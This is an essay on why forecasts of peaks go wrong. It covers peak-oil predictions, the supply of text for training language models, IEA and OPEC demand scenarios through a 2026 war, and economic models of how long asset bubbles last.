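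Sorrell and colleagues declined to name a year. They tried a wide range of stock sizes and production-curve shapes, and got peaks for conventional oil anywhere from 2009 to 2031. They judged a peak before 2030 likely and saw a "significant risk" of one before 2020. They also stressed that an extra billion barrels delays the peak by only a few days. The abstract of *Oil futures*, a later paper from the same project, repeats that large differences in the stock change the date relatively little.

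Each extra billion barrels would delay the peak by only three and a half days, but published estimates of U ran from 2,000 billion to 4,300 billion barrels, a difference that would move the peak by 22 years. A government that needs decades to replace oil might reasonably call that a narrow window, as Sorrell and colleagues did, but it is almost no help in judging whether the peak would come in 2010 or 2030. Sorrell said in Elektor's *The global oil depletion report* that precise forecasts of the peak made "no sense", because the data were unreliable and a bumpy plateau was more likely than a sharp peak.

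### The case made by Adelman and Lynch

Morris Adelman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that forecasters should not start from a fixed stock. In his view, reserves are like the goods in a shop's storeroom. The owner reorders as customers buy, and the amount in the storeroom is a poor guide to how much the factories can make. Oil gets harder to extract as companies use up the best deposits, but they also learn more about where oil is and how to get it out. Adelman saw the price as the uncertain result of these opposing effects. Nobody can tell in advance how much oil people will want to extract before something else becomes cheaper, so U is an outcome of extraction and can't be used to predict it.

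His former student Michael Lynch applied this argument to the peak-oil forecasts. In *Lessons of an Oil Market Analyst*, Lynch (2019) complains that forecasters considered only geology and mistook the effects of politics and prices for depletion. British output fell after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and Soviet output fell when the Soviet Union collapsed. Lynch says Campbell extrapolated both declines "with disastrous results". British output recovered and reached a higher peak in 1999.

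In *Three world oil forecasts predict peak oil production* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003), Richard Duncan, who forecast that world oil production would peak in 2006, counted 24 countries as already past their peaks. The two largest producers on his list, the United States and the former Soviet Union, have since passed their old records. Duncan did allow that some of the countries might reach new peaks.

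Lynch also points out that the alarming comparisons are old. President Carter said in 1977 that the world needed the output of a new Saudi Arabia every three years just to stay even, and that this could not continue. Sorrell and colleagues gave the same figure in 2009. It may have been correct both times, but world output grew through most of the years between. The need to replace declining fields is therefore normal for the industry and doesn't show that a peak is near.

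Geologists replied that if price and knowledge control supply, high prices should bring large discoveries. Boyle and Bentley quote Hubbert's observation that when prices soared in the 1970s, American companies drilled much more but found only slightly more oil. Hubbert noted that the amount found per foot of exploratory drilling had fallen from an early rate of about 200 barrels to 8. Bentley adds that much of the oil that brought prices down in the 1980s, from Alaska, the North Sea and Mexico, came from fields that companies had found before the price shocks. World discoveries peaked in the 1960s, and since about 1980 the world has extracted more oil each year than it has found.

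These facts show that conventional oil was getting harder to find, which Adelman never denied. They don't show when the extra difficulty would outweigh new methods, and in the United States fracking more than offset it by making a different kind of rock productive. Lynch and Adelman therefore have the stronger argument about method. Their own theory, however, is compatible with a peak next year or in 2100, so production figures can't refute it, and an oil company or government that has to plan for a peak learns little from it. Bentley complained that for about twenty years the theory's influence discouraged people from measuring depletion at all.

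### Has conventional crude reached its top?

Defenders of the forecasts reply that the forecasts were about conventional oil and were right about it. The Post Carbon Institute, a research group sympathetic to the idea of peak oil, says conventional oil output "flatlined" after the 2008 financial crisis while unconventional output soared. On this account, American shale oil hid a peak in conventional output that had already happened.

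Data on output by type support much of this reply. The figures below, in millions of barrels per day (mb/d), combine the Energy Institute's totals with approximate amounts for tight oil and oil sands.

| Type of oil | 2005 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tight oil | 0.5 | 9 | +8.5 |
| Canadian oil sands | 1 | 3.5 | +2.5 |
| All other crude and condensate | 72.5 | 73.5 | +1 |
| Total crude and condensate | 74 | 86 | +12 |
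| Natural gas liquids | 8 | 15 | +7 |

American tight oil supplied about 70% of the growth in crude production in the twenty years after 2005, and tight oil and oil sands together supplied more than 90%. Production of all other crude grew by little more than 1% in that time, after growing by roughly a third in the previous twenty years. Campbell and Laherrère deserve credit for predicting in 1995 that a change would come in about 2005.

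But they and most of the others forecast a decline, and by the definition used here a top must be followed by one. In the three forecasts that Duncan compared, output fell by an average of 2.5% a year for twenty years after the peak. At that rate, the 72.5 mb/d of 2005 would have shrunk to about 44 mb/d by 2025. Actual output of the same kinds of oil was two thirds higher than that. Duncan had noticed the problem in 2003, when he calculated that the combined output of his 24 post-peak countries had fallen by only 0.23% a year.

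Under the IEA's narrower definition, which leaves out condensate, conventional crude production fell by about 2.5 mb/d between 2008 and 2018. This is the best evidence for a peak, but the decline was less than 4% in ten years, much slower than the forecasters expected. Laherrère no longer uses the early date. The 2022 paper puts the peak in conventional oil at 2019, fourteen years later than he and Campbell forecast in 1995, although the two works may define conventional oil differently.

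It is also unclear how much depletion contributed to the plateau. Lynch points out that OPEC held back output to support the price and that political trouble cut supply from Iran, Libya, Nigeria and Venezuela. Competition from shale also took customers from conventional producers and made some of their projects unprofitable. But conventional output barely grew from 2011 to 2013 even though oil cost more than $100 a barrel, which is hard to explain unless new conventional oil had become expensive to find and develop.

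Early in the plateau, one peak-oil writer looked at why his own forecast had failed. In Resilience's *Looking in the rear view mirror* (2011), he recalled telling an Australian Senate inquiry in 2006 that a fall in world output would be "self-evident by 2010", a forecast he had thought cautious. He attributed the miss to high prices, which had led companies to develop previously unprofitable fields, and to output from existing fields falling by only about 3.5% a year, at the low end of what forecasters had assumed. Neither reason has much to do with the size of U, so his date would have been wrong even with a correct estimate of the stock.

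### The Simmons–Tierney bet

In August 2005 Simmons bet John Tierney, a New York Times columnist and admirer of Julian Simon, $5,000 that the price of oil would average at least $200 a barrel over 2010, in 2005 dollars. Oil was then about $65 a barrel. Tierney had offered the bet in the spirit of Simon's wager with Ehrlich, and Simon's widow, Rita, took half of Tierney's side.

For three years Simmons seemed to be winning. The price of oil passed $145 in July 2008, but then the financial crisis cut demand and the price fell below $40 by December. The average for 2010 was just under $80, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died that August, and the colleagues handling his affairs paid the $5,000.

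The recession hurt Simmons, as an earlier one had hurt Ehrlich, but it doesn't explain why he lost his bet. Even the highest daily price of 2008 was well below $200, as was the average for every year up to 2025. Simmons correctly predicted that production of conventional crude would stop growing. But high prices led consumers to use less oil and made fracking profitable, so the shortage of conventional crude did not keep oil prices rising as he expected.

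A bet on price is a poor test of a forecast of output, as the Ehrlich–Simon bet also showed. But unlike most of the forecasts in the table, this bet specified a number, a period and a way to settle it, and five years later nobody disputed who had won.

### Running out of text

The same kind of forecast has recently appeared in artificial intelligence. Developers train language models on human-written text, and for years they made each new training set much larger than the last. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, compared that growth with the amount of text in existence and predicted that developers would exhaust the high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised the forecast, predicting that developers would use all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

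The estimated stock of text had grown for reasons similar to those that raise estimates of oil reserves. The first estimate of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly half from books, scientific papers and similar collections and half from the web. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model as well as the curated collections or better. This made the usable stock about five times larger, much as a new extraction method turns poor rock into reserves. Others showed that a model can learn from the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five, much as extracting a larger share of the oil in a field increases reserves. The new estimate was about 300 trillion tokens.

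A stock thirty times larger delayed the expected date by only about four years, because training sets were growing so fast. At growth of 2.4 times a year, the rate that Villalobos and colleagues used, a thirtyfold increase takes ln(30)/ln(2.4), or 3.9 years. *The Limits to Growth* uses the same logarithm. If oil consumption grew by 1% or 2% a year, the same proportional error in the stock would shift the date by centuries.

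The 2022 forecast was right about how fast training sets would grow. Developers passed the estimated limit on schedule, but by then it no longer constrained them. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the whole stock of high-quality text in the first estimate, and the Chinese company Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025.

As of December 2026, the revised forecast is in the first year of its range and can't yet be scored. If training sets kept growing by 2.4 times a year from Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion in the second half of 2027. The leading American companies do not publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders may not know when they reach that level. Unlike oil, text isn't used up when developers use it, and they can add model-written text, images and recorded speech. Reaching the limit would therefore stop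 the growth in new human text per model but would not require a decline, and AI could continue to progress by other means.

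## Peaks in demand: coal, oil and carbon dioxide

Campbell, Deffeyes and Simmons expected oil output to fall because companies would be unable to extract enough. More recent forecasters mostly expect a peak because buyers will want less while plenty remains in the ground, as happened with Pennsylvania's anthracite. Electric cars replace petrol cars, wind and solar power replace coal-fired power stations, and governments speed up the change with subsidies, taxes and bans. The best-known of these projections come from the IEA, which publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every autumn. They do not depend on an estimate of the ultimate stock, but their dates are no easier to get right.

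### When two growth rates cancel

Use of a fuel grows at the rate energy demand would raise it, minus the rate at which substitutes displace it. If extra driving would add 2% a year to a country's petrol use and electric cars take away 1%, petrol use grows by 1% a year. If that growth slows by 0.1 percentage points each year as electric cars spread, petrol use peaks in ten years. In general, if growth is now g and slows by d a year, the peak is g/d years away, and use rises by g²/(2d) before then.

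| Growth now | Slowing per year | Years to the top | Further rise before the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 10 | 5% |
| 1.5% | 0.1 points | 15 | 12% |
| 1% | 0.07 points | 14 | 7% |
| 0.5% | 0.1 points | 5 | 1.3% |

The peak comes five years later if growth is half a percentage point higher, and four years later if growth slows slightly less each year. The slowdown is harder to measure than the growth rate. If weather, recessions and reporting errors typically move each year's figure by 1%, a forecaster with ten years of data can't tell whether growth is slowing by 0.1 points a year or not slowing at all. With twenty years of data, the forecaster can narrow the slowdown to between 0.07 and 0.13 points a year. That still puts the peak anywhere from 8 to 14 years away, even if the forecaster knows the present growth rate exactly.

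The peak is also very flat, like the one on Deffeyes's bell curve. If growth slows by 0.1 percentage points a year, use stays within 1% of its maximum for about nine years.

Scientists have directly estimated how close the two rates are for carbon dioxide. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) describes research by the Global Carbon Project, an international team that compiles yearly emissions. The team found that growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Suppose rising demand would add 1.5% a year to emissions and the substitutes remove 1 percentage point of that. If the amount they remove grows by 10% a year, it offsets all of the added emissions in a little over four years. If it grows by 5% a year, this takes more than eight years. If it grows by 10%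 but energy demand speeds up and would add 2% a year, it takes about seven years.

According to the same article, total emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, grew by an average of 1.7% a year in 2006–15 and 0.3% a year in 2016–25. Growth therefore slowed by 0.14 percentage points a year. If it had kept slowing at that rate from the middle of the second decade, emissions would have peaked in about 2023. But the Global Carbon Project expects them to reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, so this simple calculation was at least three years early, although growth did slow.

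### Coal use after 2018

World coal use fell for a few years after 2014, and by 2018 some analysts thought it had peaked. That year Carbon Brief, a climate news site, reported that the IEA's outlook pointed to this possibility. The site's article on the newest outlook, *IEA* (Evans, 2026), links to its coverage of every edition since 2015. The table lists peaks that journalists reported from some of those editions.

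| Edition | Peak | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Coal use may already have peaked | Early by at least 8 years if the expected 2026 record stands |
| 2021 | Fossil fuel use by 2025, if countries meet their climate pledges | Untested, because countries did not meet them |
| 2022 | Fossil fuel use within five years | Open until the end of 2027 |
| 2023 | Carbon dioxide emissions as soon as 2023 | Early by at least 2 years |
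| 2024 | Oil before 2030 in every main scenario | Open |
| 2025 | Coal at or near its peak, oil around 2030, gas by 2035, under stated policies | Coal still rising, the others open |
| 2026 | Coal before 2030, carbon dioxide perhaps in 2025 | Open |

Coal forecasts have the worst record. World coal use passed 8 billion tonnes for the first time in 2022. In 2023 the IEA forecast that it would fall by 2.3% by 2026, but it kept rising and reached 8.84 billion tonnes in 2025. MacroBusiness' *Global coal demand continues to rise* (2026) reports that demand is now about a billion tonnes above what the agency expected five years earlier. The article puts the gap at about 9%, though a billion tonnes would be closer to 13%. On either figure, coal use grew roughly two percentage points a year faster than expected, which is four times the error that delays the peak by five years in the first table.

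The predicted coal peaks were too early because demand for electricity, above all in China and India, grew much faster than expected. The IEA's outlooks also underestimated the growth of solar power for most of the past two decades, which on its own should have made the predicted peaks too late, but the extra demand outweighed the extra solar.

Even so, the IEA's scenarios differ less on coal than on oil. According to New Energy World, the magazine of the Energy Institute, coal use starts to fall before the end of the decade in the 2025 outlook, even if governments adopt no new policies. The similarity between scenarios is weak evidence that the date is right, because they share a model and much of their data.

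### Scenarios and their readers

The IEA's defence is that it does not forecast peaks. Its outlooks contain scenarios, which differ in the policies they assume. Evans sets out the main ones:

- The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in law or in force. In effect, governments abandon everything else they have planned.
- The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into force. It does not assume that they will keep every promise.
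- The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 scenario works backwards from a limit of 1.5°C of warming in 2100 to the changes that would achieve it.

The agency left out the Current Policies Scenario for five years before restoring it in the 2025 edition. In the 2024 edition, oil demand peaked before 2030 in all three main scenarios, so a reader could easily conclude that the peak was certain. In the restored scenario, demand rises from about 100 mb/d in 2024 to 113 mb/d in 2050. Argus Media reports that under stated policies, demand peaks at 102 mb/d around 2030 and falls to 97 mb/d by 2050, mainly because drivers in China switch to electric cars. Average growth in the two scenarios differs by only about 0.6 percentage points a year, yet demand peaks before 2050 only under stated policies.

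The press drew opposite conclusions from that edition on 12 November 2025, the day the agency published it. Fortune (2025) wrote that demand for oil and coal was "expected to reach a peak around 2030". S&P Global (2025) reported that the oil peak could be another quarter of a century away and called the path with rising demand the "base scenario". Both articles stated their policy assumptions. The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years* (2025) stated its assumption in the opening sentence but not in the first half of the headline. Carbon Brief's *IEA* (Evans and Nam, 2025) treated stated policies as the normal course and described fossil fuel use as still on track to peak before 2030 unless governments abandoned those policies. Each outlet in effect turned a scenario into a forecast by treating it as the default.

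The agency's critics did the same. In *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, a critique from an American energy think tank, Atkinson, Sieminski and Mills (2026) called the 2025 edition a "consequential recalibration". The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that opposes most climate regulation, criticised an earlier scenario for "unrealistic forecasts", including a peak in oil demand before 2030. It then welcomed the 113 mb/d figure as closer to what other forecasters expected. But according to Argus Media, the IEA had stressed that the scenario behind that figure did not even represent business as usual, because it assumed that weak infrastructure and a lack of finance would slow the spread of new technology.

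The defence is right about the outlooks, because a later peak doesn't show that a scenario's reasoning was wrong if governments repealed the policies it assumed. But the agency has also made plain forecasts. Fatih Birol, its executive director, wrote in the Financial Times in September 2023 that demand for coal, oil and gas would each peak this decade on existing policy settings. Its medium-term oil report of June 2025 forecast that demand would level off at about 105.5 mb/d by 2030. Its coal market reports also make forecasts, which have repeatedly been too low.

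### The war and the 2026 outlook

The war with Iran curbed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. In the second quarter of 2026, world oil demand was about 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, because oil was scarcer and more expensive. In July, Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID* quoted Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution, who thought the disruption "scary enough" to change the behaviour of governments and consumers and hasten a decline that was coming anyway.

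The IEA repeatedly cut its forecast for oil demand growth in 2026. In April, The Nation Thailand reported a forecast rise of 0.64 mb/d, down from 0.85 (*IEA cuts 2026 oil demand outlook as Middle East war rattles markets*, 2026). By June, the forecast was a fall of 1.1 mb/d (World Oil, *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand outlook as Hormuz reopening nears*, 2026), and in August it was a fall of 1.6 (Gulf News, *Global oil demand expected to decline by 1.6 mb/d in 2026*). The forecast had dropped by almost 2.5 mb/d during the year it covered. By comparison, the 2025 stated-policies scenario had demand rising by only 2 mb/d in total between 2024 and its peak around 2030.

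Coal use, by contrast, rose as countries with spare coal-fired power stations ran them harder to make up for less gas arriving by sea, Mining Weekly reported in September in *Global coal demand forecast to rise by 1.2% in 2026* (2026). The IEA had expected coal use to fall in 2026 but now expects a record 8.94 billion tonnes. In *Loaded for Bear*, a column in South Africa's Daily Maverick, Stoddard (2026) also blames a very strong El Niño, the warming of the Pacific that disrupts weather around the world. Stoddard thinks coal may set further records in the next year or two, but that this could be its "last gasp".

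The main scenarios in the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, changed little, according to Evans, so oil demand in the stated-policies scenario presumably still peaks around 2030. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, a Reuters report, puts the scenario's 2035 demand at just over 101 mb/d, slightly above the 100 in the previous edition. For coal, Industrial Info Resources' *IEA* reports a peak before 2030 and a gradual decline to 2035. In 2025 the agency had described coal as at or close to its peak, so the date has slipped a little or at least become vaguer.

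The agency put most of the war's possible long-term effect into a new Additional Response Case, in which worried governments speed up electrification and save energy. In this case, oil demand falls to 97 mb/d in 2035, 4.4 mb/d below the stated-policies path, and to 85 mb/d in 2050. The agency also projects that, if the danger to shipping persists, the need for oil through the strait would fall from 20 mb/d before the crisis to under 2 mb/d by 2035. That drop is about four times as large as the extra fall in demand, so most of it would have to come from sending oil by other routes or buying it elsewhere.

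Birol introduced the scenarios with the words "none of which are forecasts" (agency press release, quoted in Headwaters Wire, *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector*, 2026). But he also made a forecast, saying that he saw no "credible pathway" back to the energy world before the war. The outlook itself is more restrained about fossil fuels, with only incremental cuts in demand in four of its five pathways (Beer, *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, 2026).

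### Did emissions peak in 2025?

According to the new outlook, global carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2025. Holder, in *IEA*, reports that energy-related emissions rose by 0.4% that year to an all-time high. For 2026, the Global Carbon Project projects that emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by 0.4% to 38.2 billion tonnes. Its range is from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so 2026 could still set another record. Total emissions will probably set a record in any case, because fires and forest damage in south-east Asia have raised emissions from land use. As with the different definitions of oil, whether there is a possible peak depends on which series is used.

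The war accounts for the projected fall. Emissions from oil are down by 1.9%, and oil produces about a third of all fossil emissions, so this lowers the total by about 0.6%. Had oil emissions stayed level, the total would have risen by about 0.2%. This estimate leaves out the extra coal that power companies burned because gas was scarce, so the war's net effect was probably somewhat smaller. Still, if 2025 proves to be the peak, a forecaster who chose that year because of electric cars and solar panels will have picked the right date without accounting for the war.

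The substitutes still mattered because they helped bring growth in total emissions so close to zero by 2025 that a disruption that cut emissions by 0.6% could turn it negative. When emissions were growing by 1.7% a year, the same cut would only have slowed that growth. A forecaster can estimate when growth will get that close to zero, but none of the models used for these peaks could have predicted a war in 2026.

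By November, the conflict had kept 2.8 billion barrels of Gulf oil off the market. Forecasters who date the world peak from the remaining oil stock would reason that leaving this oil in the ground delays the peak by about four weeks, the time the world takes to use that much. If demand sets the date, the same loss might bring the peak forward by five years.

Whether a shock sets the date of the peak depends on how much of the lost demand returns. Suppose use of a fuel is growing by 0.5% a year and that growth is slowing by 0.1 points a year. Without a shock, use would rise by another 1.3% and peak in five years. If a shock permanently removes 2% of demand, use never regains its old level, so the peak is the year before the shock. If it permanently removes only 1%, use still peaks five years later, slightly above its old level. A small difference in how consumers behave after the crisis can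 therefore move the peak by five years. When growth is 1% a year, the permanent loss has to exceed 5% to stop use from regaining its old level, so early in the slowdown even a severe crisis is unlikely to set the date.

Oil use has recovered from larger falls. In 2020 the pandemic cut demand by about 9%, and that September BP published three scenarios. In two of them, demand never returned to its 2019 level, but it passed that level in 2023. After the price shock of 1979, world oil use fell by about a tenth in four years and took roughly ten years to set a new record. Some effects of that shock were permanent. Power companies stopped burning most of their oil, and world oil use per person has never regained its 1979 level. But growth in population and car ownership outweighed these changes. The best reason to think that this recovery could be weaker is that electric cars are a better substitute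 than any drivers had in 1979.

In August the IEA forecast that oil demand would recover fully, rising by 2.4 mb/d in 2027 to 0.8 mb/d above its 2025 level. That rise would add about 0.75% to fossil emissions, more than the 0.4% they are losing this year, so 2025 could remain the peak year for emissions only if coal or gas emissions fell. Coal emissions may well fall. If gas supplies return and power companies then burn less coal, the war may also have made 2026 the peak year for coal by raising coal use that year. The strait was still not back to normal in early December, and according to the IEA's *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026), the scale of the lasting change depends on how long the disruption continues.

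### OPEC's view

OPEC drew the opposite conclusion from the war. It published its outlook on 18 June 2026, the day the United States and Iran signed a deal to end the fighting. According to the trade weekly MEES, OPEC raised its base-case forecast of oil demand in 2050 from 122.9 to 124.1 mb/d and saw "no peak in oil demand on the horizon".

| Projection | Oil demand in 2050 (mb/d) |
|---|---|
| OPEC base case, 2026 | 124 |
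| IEA Current Policies Scenario, 2025 | 113 |
| IEA Stated Policies Scenario, 2025 | 97 |
| IEA Additional Response Case, 2026 | 85 |

The two organisations count slightly different liquids, but that explains only a few mb/d of the gap. OPEC's figure implies average growth of about 0.7% a year from the present level, while the stated-policies path implies a decline of about 0.1% a year. The difference between a peak around 2030 and no peak before 2050 is therefore less than one percentage point of growth a year. One year's demand figures cannot show which is right, especially if there is a war that year.

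Both sides also appeal to energy security. Argus Media's *Opec revises 2050 oil demand forecast higher* (2026) reports that OPEC sees governments and companies giving more weight to security, affordability and investment in oil and gas. Birol sees former energy importers deciding to "build energy at home". His account fits importers without their own oil, such as Japan and most of Europe, while OPEC's fits countries that can drill for more. China, the largest importer, has so far behaved more as Birol describes. The Global Carbon Project expects its oil emissions to fall by 4.6% in 2026, the largest drop of any major region, but some of that fall is a response to scarce and expensive oil.

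OPEC has an interest in high forecasts, since they encourage investment in its members' industry and discourage governments from planning to use less oil. Yet in 2020, when demand was at its lowest during the pandemic, OPEC projected that oil use would level off at about 109 million barrels a day around 2040. It dropped that plateau from later outlooks after demand recovered.

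## Why a bubble can outlast its diagnosis

The technology bubble of the 1990s and the housing bubble of the 2000s both lasted for years after people had correctly identified them. This is puzzling because market prices, unlike an oil well's output, depend on what people expect. If enough traders believed that prices would crash next year, they would sell now and cause the crash now, so it seems that a bubble should end as soon as well-informed traders recognise it. The economist Eugene Fama, whom Brunnermeier quotes in lecture slides on bubbles, suggested in 1965 that sophisticated traders might burst bubbles "before they really get under way". Economists have two main explanations for why bubbles last longer than this. Betting against a bubble is expensive and dangerous, and staying in one can be profitable.

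### The cost of betting against a high price

A trader who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, ideally for less. The trader pays the owner a fee for the loan and leaves a deposit, called margin, with a broker. If the price rises, the broker demands a larger deposit and closes the position if the trader can't pay. A trader who correctly predicts a fall in price can therefore run out of money before it happens.

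Shleifer and Vishny (1997) show in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that a trader can be forced to close a bet at a loss even when it is certain to pay in the end. In their example, two identical contracts to deliver German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks. When the two prices meet, the trader makes 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader must find another 5,000 marks at once or close the position at a loss. A bet against an overpriced share is riskier, because there is no date by which the price must return to a sensible level, and it may never do so.

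Most professionals also make these bets with other people's money. When a fund loses, its clients can't easily tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent, so they may rationally withdraw their money even though the bet now offers a bigger profit. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of an asset worth 1 that sells for 0.90 because some traders are too pessimistic. A group of funds has put all its money into the asset. If the pessimism deepens, the price falls to 0.76. The funds lose 15% on the price, and withdrawals leave them with 18% less money than they started with. They then have to sell part of their holdings when the asset is cheapest. If they could have replaced the lost money, the price would have fallen only to 0.80. Funds that bet against an overpriced asset face the same problem when its price climbs further.

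Funds can protect themselves from withdrawals by making clients lock up their money for one to three years. Shleifer and Vishny thought such terms were uncommon because clients fear being stuck with a bad manager. They also pointed out that lenders may demand repayment even sooner than clients do. Traders with fresh money could also step in, but in an extreme market most specialists have already committed theirs.

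This explains why few traders bet against a bubble, but not why a trader who recognises one would keep overpriced shares, since selling them requires no loan or deposit.

### Choosing when to sell

Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, explain why such a trader might wait. Their model works as follows:

- A share price grows at a rate g, which is higher than the interest rate r. At first, good news about the business justifies the growth. At a random moment it stops doing so, but enthusiastic buyers keep the price rising at the same rate. The chance of that moment coming is λ per year.
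- From then on, part of the price is a bubble. The bubble's share of the price, β, grows with time.
- Professional traders discover the mispricing one after another, at an even pace, over η years. Each knows when he or she found out, but not how many others found out earlier.
- The bubble bursts when a fraction κ of the professionals have sold, because the enthusiasts can't buy any more shares. The price then drops at once to its true value. If the professionals never sell enough, the bubble bursts anyway at some maximum size.

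If everyone knew when the bubble had begun, it could not last. Each professional would want to sell just before the others, so they would all move their sales earlier until nobody waited. In the model they can't do this, because none of them knows who is first.

A trader who has discovered the mispricing compares the gain from waiting a little longer with the risk. Over a short time, waiting earns g − r more than selling and collecting interest. It also carries a chance of losing the bubble's share of the price, β. If h is the hazard rate of a burst, the two balance when

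h = (g − r) / β

The trader holds the shares until the yearly chance of a burst reaches a threshold, which is the shares' extra annual growth over savings divided by the fraction of the price that is a bubble. If shares are rising 20 percentage points a year faster than savings and half the price is a bubble, the trader sells when the chance of a burst reaches 40% a year.

The hazard rises as the trader waits. At first, the trader may have been among the last to find out, so the burst may be very near, or among the first, so it may be years away. Each month without a burst rules out some of the earliest possible dates, and the remaining probability is squeezed into a shorter period. If x years remain until the latest possible date, the hazard is λ/(1 − e^(−λx)), which is slightly more than 1/x when λ is small. In equilibrium every trader sells when x has shrunk to ηκ, the time it takes for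 enough traders to learn of the mispricing. At the burst, the bubble's share of the price is therefore

β = (g − r)(1 − e^(−ληκ)) / λ

Suppose the price grows at a continuously compounded 25% a year, the interest rate is 5%, and λ is 5% a year. Professionals take four years to discover the mispricing, and three quarters of them must sell to end the bubble, so ηκ is three years. The formula gives a β of 56%. If the true value grows at the interest rate once the bubble has begun, the bubble reaches that size after 4.07 years. Each trader sells 1.07 years after discovering the mispricing.

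By the third year enough professionals know about the bubble to burst it, and by the fourth year all of them know. It is still growing, because nobody knows that everyone knows. Levin (2006) explains, in lecture notes also titled *Bubbles and Crashes*, that learning this takes another full discovery period, which here brings the total to eight years from the start.

Shares worth 100 when the bubble began reach 277 just before the burst, then fall to 123. The first trader to find out about the bubble sells after 1.07 years and, with interest, has 152 when it bursts. The trader who sells last before the crash has 277. Anyone who sold at the very beginning has 123, so they gained nothing over those who held on through the crash.

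The length of the bubble depends heavily on quantities that nobody can observe:

| Case | Each trader waits (years) | Bubble lasts (years) | Fall at the burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.1 | 4.1 | 56% |
| Discovery takes five years instead of four | 2.0 | 5.8 | 68% |
| Price grows at 30% instead of 25% | 1.8 | 4.8 | 70% |
| Half must sell instead of three quarters | 0.4 | 2.4 | 38% |

Each extra year that professional traders take to discover the bubble makes it last 1.7 years longer, because each trader also waits longer before selling. Faster growth prolongs the bubble too, by raising the reward for staying in. If the traders discover the bubble slowly enough, they never burst it, and it grows to its maximum size.

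A trader in the first case who predicted a crash on discovering the mispricing would always be early, by between four weeks and four years, and by about two years on average. This is a reason to expect correct warnings about bubbles to come too soon. The model can't be used to estimate how often warnings are correct, because every trader in it who believes there is a bubble is right. Abreu and Brunnermeier also assume that the price rises smoothly and that traders can't tell from it who has sold. In a real market, traders disagree about whether there is a bubble at all, and the two economists reasonably expect this disagreement to make a bubble last longer.

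### How minor news can set the date

Traders could burst the bubble earlier if they had a shared signal to sell. The signal has to be unexpected, because if traders planned to sell on a certain Friday, each would try to sell on the Thursday, and the plan would fail. An unexpected event can work even if it contains no information about what the shares are worth, as long as traders believe that others will react to it.

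Suppose such events are rare, and that in the four-year example every trader who knows about the bubble sells when one occurs. An event shortly after the three-year mark bursts the bubble because more than three quarters of the professionals know by then, but the same event six months before that mark fails because only 62.5% know. Traders learn from the failure that the bubble is younger than they had feared, so even those who had sold before the event buy back their shares. A sharp fall in prices can likewise start a crash, or strengthen the bubble if prices recover.

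The events traders react to can also change. Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that American trade figures moved the stock market in the 1980s, but in the late 1990s traders ignored them and watched statements by Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve. A forecaster who measured the overpricing perfectly would still have to guess which news traders will treat as a signal and when it will arrive.

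If minor news sets the date of a crash, historians should have trouble finding a cause big enough to explain it, and they often do. The American economist Dean Baker, who warned of both the technology and the housing bubbles, finds it hard to name any event that set off either collapse (Baker, in *When Does the AI Bubble Burst?*). Popular explanations for the fall in technology shares include a Barron's article dated 20 March 2000, which listed internet companies that were running out of cash, and a court ruling against Microsoft on 3 April. But the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had already peaked on 10 March, so these events may have deepened the fall but cannot have started it.

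The lack of an obvious cause is only weak support for the model, because prices would also fall without one if buyers ran out of money.

### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, checked whether sophisticated investors really did stay in. Hedge funds are private investment funds that can borrow and sell short, so they should be best able to bet against a bubble. Large investors have to report their American shareholdings every quarter, and Brunnermeier and Nagel collected the reports of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. They chose managers from lists published before 1998, so that the sample would not favour those who later did well. They defined technology shares as those of the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. These shares quadrupled in price in about two years, then lost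 more than half of the gain by the end of 2000.

In the third quarter of 1999, hedge funds raised the proportion of their share portfolios invested in this group from 16% to 29%. The group's shares then almost doubled by February 2000. When the Nasdaq peaked, the proportion was 31%, compared with 21% for the market as a whole. The funds' exposure relative to the market was greatest in September 1999, about six months before the peak.

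The reports leave out short positions, so the funds could also have been betting against the same shares. Brunnermeier and Nagel tested this by measuring how the funds' returns moved with technology shares. They found that only the specialist short-sellers had bet against technology. Most funds used short positions to reduce their exposure to the market in general and remained heavily exposed to technology.

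It is harder to establish that the managers knew prices were too high. The best evidence is that they tended to sell individual technology shares before those shares collapsed, and move into others that were still rising. A portfolio copying their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5% a quarter, even after allowing for recent price trends, so the managers were doing more than following rising prices. They had no such success outside technology, which suggests that they were good at judging other investors' enthusiasm.

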